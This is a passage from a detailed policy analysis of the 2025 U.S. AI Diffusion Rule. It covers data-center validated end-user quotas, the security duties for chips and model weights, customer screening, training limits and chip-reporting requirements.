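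A U.S. company might therefore have preferred NVEU status for a large project in one country. BIS said in the preamble that this status was open to companies from everywhere except the countries of concern, "with certain limitations" that it did not explain. But the status required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, which makes little sense for a U.S. company, so it is doubtful that BIS intended this option.

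### What approval was worth

BIS gave each country in the middle group a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for companies that relied on individual licenses. The allocation covered 2025 through 2027 and was the same for India as for Malta. Chips exported before 2025 or sent to VEUs did not count toward it.

A country could obtain up to twice the allocation, about 100,000 H100s, if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS would then add the country to a list, which was empty when the rule came out. A company applying for a license above its country's allocation could name foreign officials for BIS to contact about such assurances.

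In the first quarter of 2025, one NVEU could install 40,000 H100s, slightly fewer than the total that all license applicants in its country could share over three years. By 2027 it could have 320,000, more than six times the default allocation and more than three times the doubled one. BIS intended this gap, writing that the country allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for VEU status. Approval was nearly essential for an operator planning a large data center in the middle group.

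The U.S. cloud company in the earlier example had less to gain. Its limit of 70,000 H100s in one country was 1.4 times the default allocation, but it may not have needed to compete for that allocation. The regulation gave a presumption of approval to license applications for companies from the United States and the listed allies, and it applied the country allocation to exports to any other destination. As written, both rules cover a U.S. company's data center in Brazil, but in the preamble BIS applied the allocation only to companies headquartered outside the allied group. The U.S. company could therefore probably have kept getting licenses after Brazil's allocation ran out. For such a company, the main benefit of UVEU status was avoiding repeated applications for licenses that generally lasted one year.

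### Whether the ceilings stayed a year behind the largest clusters

BIS said it based the NVEU ceilings on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest AI models and on how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It aimed to keep each NVEU "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size needed for the most advanced models. Companies in the middle group could then build large data centers, while the largest clusters would be in the United States and the listed allies or belong to companies from those countries.

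The rule does not include the underlying analysis, but its assumptions about growth were reasonable. The ceilings tripled in the first year and rose by a factor of about 2.7 in the second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published three months after the rule, found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Growth has since been faster. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest single data-center site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of about 3.3 a year.

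The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how far behind the ceilings were. It compares the start of each quarter with the date when the largest known data center first reached or passed that quarter's ceiling.

| Quarter | NVEU ceiling (H100s) | First site at least that large | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, fourth | 100,000 | September 2024 | 13 months |
| 2026, first | 120,000 | February 2025 | 10 months |
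| 2026, second | 170,000 | February 2025 | 13 months |
| 2026, third | 220,000 | June 2025 | 12 months |
| 2026, fourth | 270,000 | June 2025 | 15 months |
| 2027, first | 320,000 | October 2025 | 15 months |

BIS's forecast was therefore quite accurate for the first two years. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI measures whole sites, while a company may train a model on only part of a site or across several linked sites. Epoch AI also estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and other public sources.

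The one-year lag limited an NVEU to far fewer chips than the largest site had. In January 2025, the ceiling of 40,000 H100s was 40 percent of the largest site's capacity. In April 2026, the ceiling was 170,000, about a quarter of the largest site's roughly 690,000.

The lag would have grown during 2027, because BIS had fixed the ceiling at 320,000 for the whole year. By December, more than two years would have passed since the first site exceeded that size. Epoch AI projects that the largest site will have about 2 million H100 equivalents by October 2027, over six times the ceiling. BIS planned to review the quotas annually for later years.

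Even a cluster a year behind the largest could train a very capable model. At peak 16-bit speed, 40,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which BIS controlled the export of a model's weights. At a third of peak speed, they would take about three months. The 320,000 H100s allowed in 2027 would take less than four days at peak speed. The ceilings alone could not keep NVEUs from training models that BIS considered sensitive, so Supplement No. 10 restricted such training separately.

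### How the quotas compare with data centers built since

Some data centers in the middle group have grown larger than the rule would have allowed a single company to build. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. The NVEU ceiling at that time was 120,000. Several owners with separate approvals could still have reached that total together, and Epoch AI's data do not show who owns the chips.

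The U.S. company Oracle had about 84,000 H100 equivalents at its site in Batam, Indonesia, in April 2026. As a UVEU, Oracle would have needed at least 1.2 million in total to have that many in one middle-group country.

If G42, an Emirati technology company, had obtained NVEU status, it could have built the first phase of Stargate UAE, its data center for OpenAI, under the rule. Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026, just below the ceiling of 270,000 for that quarter. It projected 2 million H100 equivalents for January 2028, more than six times the last ceiling that BIS set.

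## Security duties inside the data center

Seven of the 19 paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 dealt mainly with protecting chips, data and AI models. BIS rarely explained the purpose of each duty, but the threat it was meant to counter is usually clear from the wording.

| Paragraph | Main duty | Threat | Who would vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from countries of concern | Hidden access through equipment, pressure from suppliers | The operator |
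| 13 | Have no owners or other influences from countries of concern | An owner or lender who could demand access | The operator, with government review |
| 14 | Apply U.S. government security controls, guards and alarms | Hacking, burglary, tampering, seizure | An outside assessor for the NIST controls, the operator for the rest |
| 15 | Secure AI systems and model weights | Theft of weights over a network | The operator |
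| 16 | Protect shipments | Theft or tampering on the way | The operator, working with the chip supplier |
| 17 | Dispose of chips verifiably | Misuse of discarded chips | The operator |
| 18 | Vet staff and watch for insider threats | Employees acting for a foreign government | The operator |

### Owners, investors and suppliers

Paragraph 13 required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence from countries of concern. BIS took the test from the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules apply to U.S. contractors that handle classified information. The assessment would have covered the company's finances, its managers' and owners' ties to countries of concern, any record of unauthorized technology transfer, and security agreements between governments. The paragraph did not name an assessor, but the End-User Review Committee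 would presumably have done the work. The paragraph also left unclear how much influence was allowed, because its opening sentence ruled out any such influence but the list that followed called for judgments of degree.

Paragraph 3 required operators to report ownership stakes and debts held by companies from countries of concern. BIS exempted small holdings in operators whose shares traded mainly in the United States or a listed ally, but not in operators listed in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur. The limit was 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, so for any company worth more than $100 million it was $1 million. In a company worth $100 billion, that is 0.001 percent of the shares. Public companies often cannot identify such small investors, because brokers and funds hold shares on their behalf.

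The same paragraph applied U.S. limits on investment in Chinese technology to operators and their parent companies, even those that were not American. A Malaysian conglomerate that owned an approved data center might have had to give up investments in Chinese chip or AI companies, even if Malaysian law allowed those investments.

Operators also had to show that they had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on three kinds of product:

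- AI chips above the export-control threshold made by companies from countries of concern, such as Huawei's most powerful processors.
- Advanced networking equipment from such companies, in four export-control categories.
- Equipment and services that the U.S. Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks, including those of Huawei and ZTE.

It is unclear whether this duty applied outside the data center. The application form included a question about how the operator would limit listed Chinese equipment "from entering the data-center environment," but paragraph 3 did not restrict the duty to that environment. Many telecom companies outside the United States use Huawei equipment in their mobile networks. If one of them had applied to run an AI data center, the form suggests it could have kept that equipment, while paragraph 3 suggests it might have had to replace it.

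### NIST 800-53 and FedRAMP High

The most demanding security duty was to meet a U.S. government standard for cloud services. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of safeguards, called controls, for information systems, covering areas such as passwords, backups, training and locks. Each control has a code, such as PE-3 for physical access. An optional addition to that control, PE-3(3), requires guards at entrances around the clock.

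U.S. agencies choose controls from the catalog according to the damage a failure could do, and no organization applies all of them. Agencies rate the possible harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information as low, moderate or high, with high meaning that the effects could be severe or catastrophic. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the high level is typical of law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems.

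The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the White House budget office set up in 2011, applies these controls to commercial cloud services that federal agencies use. It sets controls for each level, with about 400 at High. A provider documents its controls, hires a third-party assessment organization (3PAO) to test them, and draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses the assessor finds. Usually, a federal agency then reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and FedRAMP checks the file. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment.

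Paragraph 14 required data centers to meet NIST 800-53 in a way "consistent with" FedRAMP High and added nine controls, including round-the-clock guards, a security operations center, penetration tests of the building and practical exercises for staff. Operators also had to rate advanced model weights and secret training techniques as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Under paragraph 14, BIS required an annual attestation from a 3PAO that the operator met the NIST requirements, but it did not require FedRAMP approval itself. Requiring approval would have excluded most foreign companies, because approval depends on demand from U.S. agencies. Even providers that wanted federal business told GAO they had difficulty finding an agency to sponsor them.

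The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and to have already completed a provider's certification at the High level. *Only 48 Cloud Services Hold FedRAMP High authorization*, a blog post from the security software vendor Kiteworks, counted about 80 services listed at that level in early 2025, of which 48 had full authorization. The number of companies was probably lower, since one company can have several approved services. For comparison, FedRAMP listed 559 certified services at all levels in mid-November 2026. Probably few assessors, therefore, had High-level experience, and each would have had to send staff to sites abroad every year.

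### Time and cost

FedRAMP approvals have been slow. By mid-2024 the program had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to FedRAMP (2025), and had averaged under 50 a year for the previous five. FedRAMP (2025) later reported a backlog of nearly 90 services, and it planned to complete 50 in fiscal 2025. At that pace, a service joining the queue would have waited almost two years for the final review alone. A data-center operator could have skipped this queue but would still have had to install and document several hundred controls and have them tested.

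Eight cloud providers told GAO they had each spent an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million on FedRAMP approvals between 2020 and 2022, for a total of about $12.4 million. The estimates are not directly comparable because four providers left out their own labor and contractors. One reported about $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for labor, the assessor and system upgrades. GAO did not separate the costs by level, but High approvals probably cost more than average because they involve more controls.

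These sums are small next to the price of the chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, the 40,000 H100s that a national VEU could have installed in early 2025 would have cost $1 billion, and $3.7 million is less than 0.4 percent of that. For a large operator, delay and rebuilding would probably have mattered more than the assessor's bill. A U.S. cloud company with many sites also faced uncertainty about which ones were covered, because Paragraph 14 applied to "the VEU's datacenters," which could mean every data center the company owned or only those that received chips under the program.

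### Applying a federal standard to a commercial site abroad

FedRAMP depends on a federal agency to accept the risks that remain after an assessment, but a commercial data center in Brazil has no such agency. Paragraph 14 did not specify whether an assessor could attest to a site with unresolved weaknesses, or whether BIS would decide which weaknesses were acceptable.

Responsibility for the controls is also divided between operators and their customers. Customers who rent computing infrastructure run their own software on it, and many NIST controls concern that software. The rule did not specify whether an operator had to make its customers meet those controls. Doing so would have been difficult if the customers were ordinary businesses with no connection to the U.S. government.

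FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* attributes "significant confusion" to the program's practice of applying terms and restrictions designed for federal systems to commercial ones. FedRAMP's new rules took effect on July 4, 2026. They replaced the three levels with four classes, and Class D corresponds to the former High level (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

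The new rules also changed the requirements themselves. Many NIST controls leave a value for the organization to set, such as how often it must review user accounts. FedRAMP used to set most of these values but now expects providers to choose their own. It will stop accepting new certifications under the older process on June 11, 2027. If the AI Diffusion Rule had remained in force, BIS would have had to decide whether the operators it covered should follow the old High requirements or the more flexible new ones.

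### Guards, alarms and walls

Some of the physical requirements in paragraph 14 came from the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), a design guide for rooms where the U.S. government handles classified intelligence and other highly secret programs. BIS cited three sections, on walls, emergency exits and intrusion detection.

The section on emergency exits is clear and practical. The doors must have no outside hardware, an alarm that works at all hours and a deadbolt that meets a federal specification. The section on walls is a strange choice because it sets no standard of its own. It lets builders depart from the government's suggested wall designs, for example by using thicker studs in a tall wall. An operator would have had to guess whether BIS wanted it to follow those designs.

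The section on intrusion detection calls for door and motion sensors, encrypted alarm lines and 24 hours of backup power, all of which a commercial data center could install. Other provisions are written for a military site. The alarm must work with the central monitoring system of the "Installation," and only personnel with security clearances may change its settings. The standard for installing the system, UL 2050, is available only to organizations that can show involvement in national industrial security. A private operator in Malaysia would have needed BIS to accept substitutes for these requirements.

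The Defense Department's design guide allows windows that do not open and that block sight and sound, but BIS, in paragraph 14, prohibited all windows in "server core areas." Operators also needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or sensors around the perimeter with a 15-minute response time. Operators that chose sensors would still have needed guards at the entrances under one of the nine added NIST controls.

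Operators also had to have procedures to "address and prevent" seizure of the chips, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering. Chips could be stolen, seized under a court order to pay a creditor, or taken over by the host government. A company cannot lawfully use guards to resist a court or government order, and BIS did not explain what other procedures it had in mind.

The assessor's annual attestation covered only "the above NIST 800-53 requirements." The duties on walls, windows, seizure and tampering came later in the paragraph or from other documents, so the attestation covered only those that overlapped with NIST controls. To check the rest, BIS would have had to rely on the operator or inspect the site itself.

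### Protecting model weights

Paragraph 15 made existing U.S. government advice binding on operators. They had to follow every best practice in the National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and the related recommendations of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They also had to keep records of how people used their AI systems, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and requests from outside software.

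Stricter requirements applied to the weights of models covered by ECCN 4E091, the export-control entry for advanced unpublished models. An operator had to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. This reduced the risk that an attacker could reach them through another customer's software on the same machine.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave. The weights of a large model form a far larger file than a chatbot's answers, so a limit that lets the answers through still slows an attacker who has broken into a server and is sending out the weights. This gives defenders time to notice. The operator had to review each interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and work out how much output its legitimate function needed, then monitor the output and limit it to that amount.

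If the permitted rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to limit access to a narrow application programming interface (API), which accepts a few defined types of request from outside software. The operator also had to secure the API against model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct it.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so transferring the file out in that time would require a rate of about 127 kilobytes per second. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, at roughly four bytes each, so this rate equals about 32,000 tokens per second. A service that sent 50 tokens per second to each of 1,000 users would exceed the threshold and need a narrow API. Most large commercial services already work through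 one, so the requirement mainly restricted other routes to the weights, such as tools for engineers.

The limit had two weaknesses. It applied to each interface separately, so an attacker using ten interfaces, each just below the threshold, could have extracted the file in about 18 days. The rule also did not specify whether to measure the original file or a compressed copy. An attacker willing to lose some quality could have compressed the weights to a quarter of their size and extracted them four times as fast.

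Few national VEUs would have needed these protections. In the middle group of countries, paragraph 8 allowed controlled weights to be stored only at facilities owned or operated by a company from the United States or a listed ally. An Emirati company that owned and ran a data center in Abu Dhabi could not have stored controlled weights there.

In 2024, the American research organization RAND published a five-level scale for this kind of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. Each level describes which attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 stops those states' highest-priority operations.

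BIS did not adopt this scale, and its list of measures does not match the levels exactly. The dedicated storage, output limits and insider-threat program resemble what a developer would need for level 3, and some of the physical requirements may go further. But BIS was mainly worried about countries of concern, and China is among the state attackers that levels 4 and 5 describe. The supplement did not require operators to show that they could withstand such an attacker. Meeting FedRAMP High would not have shown this either, because it sets safeguards according to the harm a breach would cause rather than the attacker's skill.

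### Shipping and disposal

Chips are easier to steal in a truck or warehouse than in a guarded building. Paragraph 16 made the operator responsible for them before they arrived. The operator had to agree on a security plan with the chip supplier, use "validated" shippers, document who held the chips at each stage, protect them against theft and tampering, and inspect and count them on arrival. BIS did not specify who would validate the shippers.

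The operator was responsible for "tracking" the chips in transit, but this duty ended with delivery. The operator also had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. That may be enough time for an investigation, but thieves could have taken the chips to another country long before BIS heard about the theft.

Paragraph 17 required the operator to have verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of chips so that nobody could use them for prohibited purposes or to exceed a quota. Old AI chips remain useful, and a buyer could combine many of them into a large cluster. Operators did not have to destroy old chips, and another provision expressly anticipated resale. The rule did not specify what evidence would make disposal verifiable, such as a certificate from a recycler or a record of serial numbers.

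### Vetting staff

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its computer systems. If people could enter without an escort, the operator had to screen them against U.S. sanctions lists and exclude those who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern, or for a party on the Entity List or a sanctions list. Those who had worked for other companies from those countries needed additional vetting for continuing ties.

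The test was based on employment history, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had worked only for European companies could pass, while a German who had once taught at a Chinese state school could not. BIS set no time limit on past employment and made no exception for junior jobs or compulsory military service. Privacy or employment law in some countries might also have restricted such checks.

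These exclusions covered physical entry but not remote access. A systems administrator working from another country could do more damage than a technician in the server room, for instance by copying model weights or giving an unauthorized customer access. The vetting plan had to include remote administrators, but the paragraph set no criteria for them. Operators also needed an insider-threat program based on CISA's guide, and such a program might have caught suspicious behavior after hiring.

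### The January 2026 deadline

Operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. BIS gave only a general reason for its delayed compliance dates, which was to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. These paragraphs probably got extra time because a company needs much longer to alter a building, vet its staff and prepare for an assessor than to certify its ownership.

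An applicant had to promise to meet the requirements of the three paragraphs by the deadline. Until then, the rules on ownership, suppliers, shipping and disposal would have applied, and paragraph 1 required a good security record or a credible plan. The reviewing agencies could also have rejected an applicant whose security plan looked weak, but no outside assessor had to confirm that the plan worked. By the end of 2025, a national VEU could have installed 100,000 H100s in one country without vetted staff, guards or an assessor's attestation.

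The delay was riskier for model weights. The license exception that let U.S. and allied companies store controlled weights abroad depended on the same three paragraphs, so those companies could have exported weights for eight months before the security conditions took effect. BIS warned that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, so stronger security in 2026 could not have reversed an earlier theft.

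## Customer screening and limits on use

Physical and network security keep intruders away from AI chips but don't restrict paying customers, who have permission to use them. Six paragraphs of Supplement No. 10, along with the logging duty in paragraph 15, therefore restricted how an approved operator could deal with customers and how its chips could be used. In most cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security specified the result and let the operator choose the method.

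| Paragraph | What BIS specified | What it left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No ties to military or military-intelligence users | How to find such ties |
| 4 | No unauthorized transfer of chips to certain companies and people | How to judge who was likely to divert chips |
| 7 | No unauthorized training of controlled models in certain places or for certain customers | How to detect such training |
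| 8 | Storage of controlled weights only in certain facilities | How to find out which weights a customer had uploaded |
| 9 | No support for prohibited weapons work, certain militaries or repression | How to learn what customers were doing |
| 11 | Continuing checks on end users, with records kept for five years | Which documents to request and how far to trace ownership |
| 15 | Logs of usage | What to look for in them |

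### Military ties and transfers of chips

Paragraph 2 barred the operator, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff (in their professional capacities) from having ties to military or military-intelligence users. Ties included research agreements and joint activities, but BIS did not specify whether an ordinary cloud contract counted.

BIS took its definitions of these users from two export rules aimed at countries such as China and Russia, but it named no countries in paragraph 2. The borrowed definition of a military user covers any country's national armed forces and police. Read literally, the paragraph would have disqualified a Malaysian telecom company that did joint research with Malaysia's own army. BIS probably meant only the countries in the two export rules.

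Paragraph 4 prohibited unauthorized transfers of advanced chips to companies located or headquartered in countries of concern. It also prohibited such transfers to people working for those countries' governments or for parties on the Entity List or U.S. sanctions lists, and to anyone who presented a high risk of helping to divert chips to those countries. An operator already needed separate permission to pass on chips received through the VEU program, so the paragraph mattered mainly for chips the operator had bought in other ways.

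Because renting computing power does not transfer a chip, paragraph 4 prevented an operator from handing a server to a Chinese company but not from letting that company use it over the internet.

### Training advanced models

Paragraph 7 limited the training of models covered by ECCN 4E091, which were mainly unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operator needed BIS's permission to train such a model in a data center outside the United States and the listed allies. It also needed permission to rent out machines in any country for a customer headquartered outside those countries to train one.

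The location restriction by itself ruled out such training at every approved data center in the middle group, whoever the customer was. Even a U.S. cloud company would have needed permission to train its own model in Brazil.

The restriction on customers affected data centers in the United States and the listed allies because paragraph 7 applied to the operator's whole corporate group. A U.S. cloud company that became a universal VEU could no longer let an Indian company train a controlled model in Ohio, although a U.S. competitor without VEU status still could. In new guidance, BIS told providers without the status only to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or inform the customer that it needed one. Like the 50 percent limit on chips abroad, the customer restriction gave some U.S. companies a reason not to apply for VEU status.

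Paragraph 7 depended on the location of the customer's headquarters, not its parent's. Paragraph 7 alone would not have stopped a British company with a Chinese parent from training a controlled model at an approved data center in Britain. This was probably an oversight, since BIS included the ultimate parent in its guidance for cloud providers. The certificate that buyers signed under the license exception for allies also included the ultimate parent, so an operator that had bought its chips under that exception could not have used the gap.

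BIS prohibited training "in whole or in part," so a developer could not avoid the limit by dividing the work among several data centers. However, an operator hosting one part would have struggled to find out about the others.

The exemption for published models also covered a published model that someone had trained further, if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. A customer in the middle group could therefore download the best published model and improve it considerably without reaching the limit.

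Supplement No. 10 also exempted the intentional publication of weights. A customer might have promised to publish its model after training, but the weights would have remained unpublished during training. BIS did not explain whether an operator could rely on such a promise.

### Fine-tuning, inference and storage of weights

Operators could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26, and 10^26 for a model trained with 4 × 10^26. The latter limit equaled the threshold at which a new model became controlled. An operator needed to know the size of the original training run to apply the limit, and developers often keep that secret. BIS did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together.

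BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out machines for inference (running a trained model) and to offer access to models through an API. It said it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. BIS wanted people around the world to be able to use advanced models while the weights and the largest clusters stayed in places it considered secure.

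Paragraph 8 made these permissions less useful for many national VEUs. A data center must hold a model's weights to run or fine-tune it, and these operators' own sites could not hold controlled weights. For example, a Malaysian company's own data center in Malaysia could run open models and smaller closed ones for its customers, but not the most advanced closed models. Its customers could still use those models through an API, with the weights stored elsewhere.

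Training can also be difficult to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which resembles inference. BIS counted fine-tuning and other later training toward the 10^26 threshold but excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data." It was unclear whether computing counted if a developer used it to have one model write training material for another.

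### Military, surveillance and repressive uses

Paragraph 9 made the operator responsible for ensuring that nobody used items subject to the EAR to support:

- activities that part 744 of the EAR already restricted, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- military and intelligence organizations of countries of concern, or others that BIS identified to the operator as a risk to national security, human rights or democracy;
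- human rights abuses or repression of democracy, including censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data.

These prohibitions applied at any scale, to inference as well as training. An operator would have breached paragraph 9 if a customer ran a small face-recognition model to track dissidents, even though paragraph 7 allowed inference.

The prohibition on repression extended beyond countries of concern, so it could have applied to work for the operator's own government. In a country that censors the internet, a state-owned telecom company might have had to refuse a government contract. BIS did not define censorship or explain who would decide whether surveillance was unlawful.

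Paragraph 9 also made no exception for operators whose customers had deceived them. Many end-use controls in the EAR apply only when the exporter knows of the prohibited use or is aware of a high probability of it, but paragraph 9 required the operator to ensure that prohibited use did not occur. BIS would presumably have considered how careful an operator had been before penalizing it, but it did not commit to doing so.

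### Finding out who the customer is

Paragraph 11 required "ongoing monitoring, evaluation, and end user due diligence," but BIS did not define these terms. The VEU provisions and their supplements did not list identity documents to collect or set a threshold for identifying a customer's owners. The limit of 1 percent or $1 million in paragraph 3 applied to investors in the operator, not in its customers.

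BIS also did not specify when an operator had to report a suspicious customer. An operator had to notify BIS if any requirement had not been met, but it had to decide for itself whether a mere suspicion that a customer was hiding its owner counted as an unmet requirement.

The application file did not fill these gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked cloud providers to describe their "identity and access management process for tenants," the customers who share a provider's systems. Identity and access management usually refers to the passwords, keys and permissions that determine who can log in and what they can do. Such a system can confirm that a person controls an account without revealing who owns the company that opened it.

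National VEUs also had to send BIS a list of current customers twice a year, so officials might have recognized a name that the operator did not. In January 2025, BIS dropped the October 2024 rule's requirement to describe each customer's use, so the list alone would not have shown how many chips a customer rented. Universal VEUs did not have to send a customer list.

The usage logs required by paragraph 15 could have helped an operator check what a customer had told it. A chatbot's computing load usually rises and falls with the number of people using it, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them. If a customer claimed to be running a chatbot but its usage looked like a training run, the operator would have had a reason to ask questions.

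BIS did not require this kind of comparison. It was also unclear whether the logs had to cover customers' own software on rented machines or only the operator's own AI services. An operator can measure power use and network traffic from outside a customer's machines, but recording what the software does may require access the customer does not want to give.

### Example: a Chinese-owned startup rents a cluster

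Suppose a startup headquartered in Singapore, with a parent company in China, asked a national VEU in Malaysia to let it use 20,000 H100s there for 90 days. The startup said it wanted to train a model for customer service.

A startup with a Chinese parent would have needed a license to buy the AI chips, but Supplement No. 10 did not prohibit a validated operator in Malaysia from renting them to the startup. Paragraph 4 did not apply because the operator would have kept the chips. Paragraph 2 might have applied if the parent was a military user and BIS considered the rental a tie to it. Paragraph 7 ruled out training a controlled model at the data center because it was in Malaysia, regardless of the startup's Chinese parent. Paragraph 8 barred the startup from bringing controlled model weights to the site, and paragraph 9 prohibited military and repressive uses.

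BIS could have added a stricter condition when it approved the operator, such as a cap on computing power for companies from countries of concern. Without such a condition, the operator would mainly have had to find out what the startup planned to do.

The size and length of the contract would have given the operator some evidence, but not enough on their own to rule out a controlled model. At peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The startup would have had to average 65 percent of that speed to reach the threshold of 10^26, which is more than large training runs usually achieve. But the chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 33 percent of peak 8-bit speed would have been enough.

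A request for 5,000 chips would have been easier to assess because, even at peak 8-bit speed, they could have performed only about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is below the threshold. But the startup could have rented 5,000 chips from each of four operators, and each operator would have seen only a contract too small to reach the threshold.

The operator would also have known the name on the account, the contact details and the source of payment. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract would have cost about $86 million. A careful operator would have asked how a new company with a few employees and no obvious investors got that money.

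Other facts would have been harder to establish:

- **Ownership.** The startup might not have volunteered that it had a Chinese parent. A company register may list only a holding company in another country, and a payment from a Singapore bank would not have revealed who controlled the startup.
- **Resale.** The startup could have let another company use its account. If that company connected through the startup's own network, the operator would have seen only the startup's address. Supplement No. 10 had no specific rule on resellers.
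- **Purpose.** The startup could have encrypted its data and kept its code private. Even an operator that read the code might not have been able to tell a customer-service model from one for military analysis, since developers can train both in much the same way.

The operator could have asked for an ownership chart, prohibited resale in the contract, required the startup to declare its largest training run, and compared it with the logs. Another operator might have accepted a signed promise from the startup. BIS did not specify which approach satisfied paragraph 11, and the less demanding operator would probably have won more business.

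If the startup had kept its training run below 10^26 operations and avoided prohibited uses, it could have sent the finished weights to its parent in China without breaching the limits in paragraphs 7 and 8. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this situation. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country of concern.

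### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

A year before the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department proposed more detailed checks on cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require U.S. providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The original concern was hackers who rented American servers under false names, attacked from them and quickly moved to others. President Trump's January 2021 order called for the identity checks, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added reports on large training runs.

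The 2021 order directed the department to specify the documents and procedures providers should use and the records they should keep. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the proposal included risk-based identity checks, steps to take when a check failed, two years of records and annual certifications. Foreign resellers of U.S. cloud services would have had to meet the same standards. Free trials also counted as cloud services, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024).

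According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the proposal would also have required a provider to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided reporting by deliberately ignoring the signs.

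The proposal was therefore more specific than Supplement No. 10 about how to check a customer, but it placed fewer limits on what the customer could do. It also applied to different companies. If the Singapore startup had gone to a U.S. cloud provider, the provider would have had to verify the startup's identity and perhaps report the training run. The Malaysian operator would have had no such duty unless it was reselling a U.S. provider's service.

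Comments on an earlier notice in 2021 show how little providers knew about their customers. Commenters told the department that providers normally required an email address and a payment method before opening an account, but collected no uniform set of data. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because sophisticated attackers could evade them. Others asked for freedom to adapt their checks to the risk. Supplement No. 10 gave operators that freedom, but without the minimum procedures in the 2024 proposal.

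The proposal has not been enacted, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on January 20, 2025, ending the presidential instruction to require the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could still finalize that part.

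## Reporting, inspection and loss of status, compared with tracking each chip

BIS would have relied mainly on approved operators to report whether they were complying. Supplement No. 10 required them to count their chips twice a year, keep records for five years, report their own breaches and cooperate with audits. It did not require chips to transmit their location.

### Chip accounts every six months

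Paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, required "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February 1 and August 1. The accounting covered the operator and all its parents and subsidiaries. It had to state how many advanced chips of each type the group had bought, moved abroad, transferred to others and installed, and who had received the transferred chips. It also had to give the group's total computing power, including that of chips awaiting installation, and account for chips lost, damaged, broken, relocated or resold.

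Suppose an operator reported 40,000 H100s at a site in February, then installed 20,000 more, scrapped 300 and sold 500. Its August report should have shown 59,200 chips on site, 300 scrapped and 500 sold, with the buyer's name. BIS could have checked the arithmetic against the February report and compared the total with the operator's quota. BIS needed worldwide figures from universal VEUs because their quotas were percentages of all the chips the group owned.

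Operators had to report chips by quantity and type but not by serial number. If an operator lost an H100 and bought another on the black market, its reported total would not have changed. BIS would also have had trouble checking purchases. U.S. export declarations cover goods leaving the United States, but many AI servers go directly from factories in Asia to data centers abroad, so BIS would have had to ask the sellers for their records.

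The paragraph also contained what was probably a drafting error. Its first part required reporting of chips installed everywhere except in the countries of concern and "countries not listed" among the allies. Read literally, this left out the whole middle group, where the quotas mattered most. The second part covered the middle group but required reporting of total computing power instead of installed chips.

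### The estimate of paperwork

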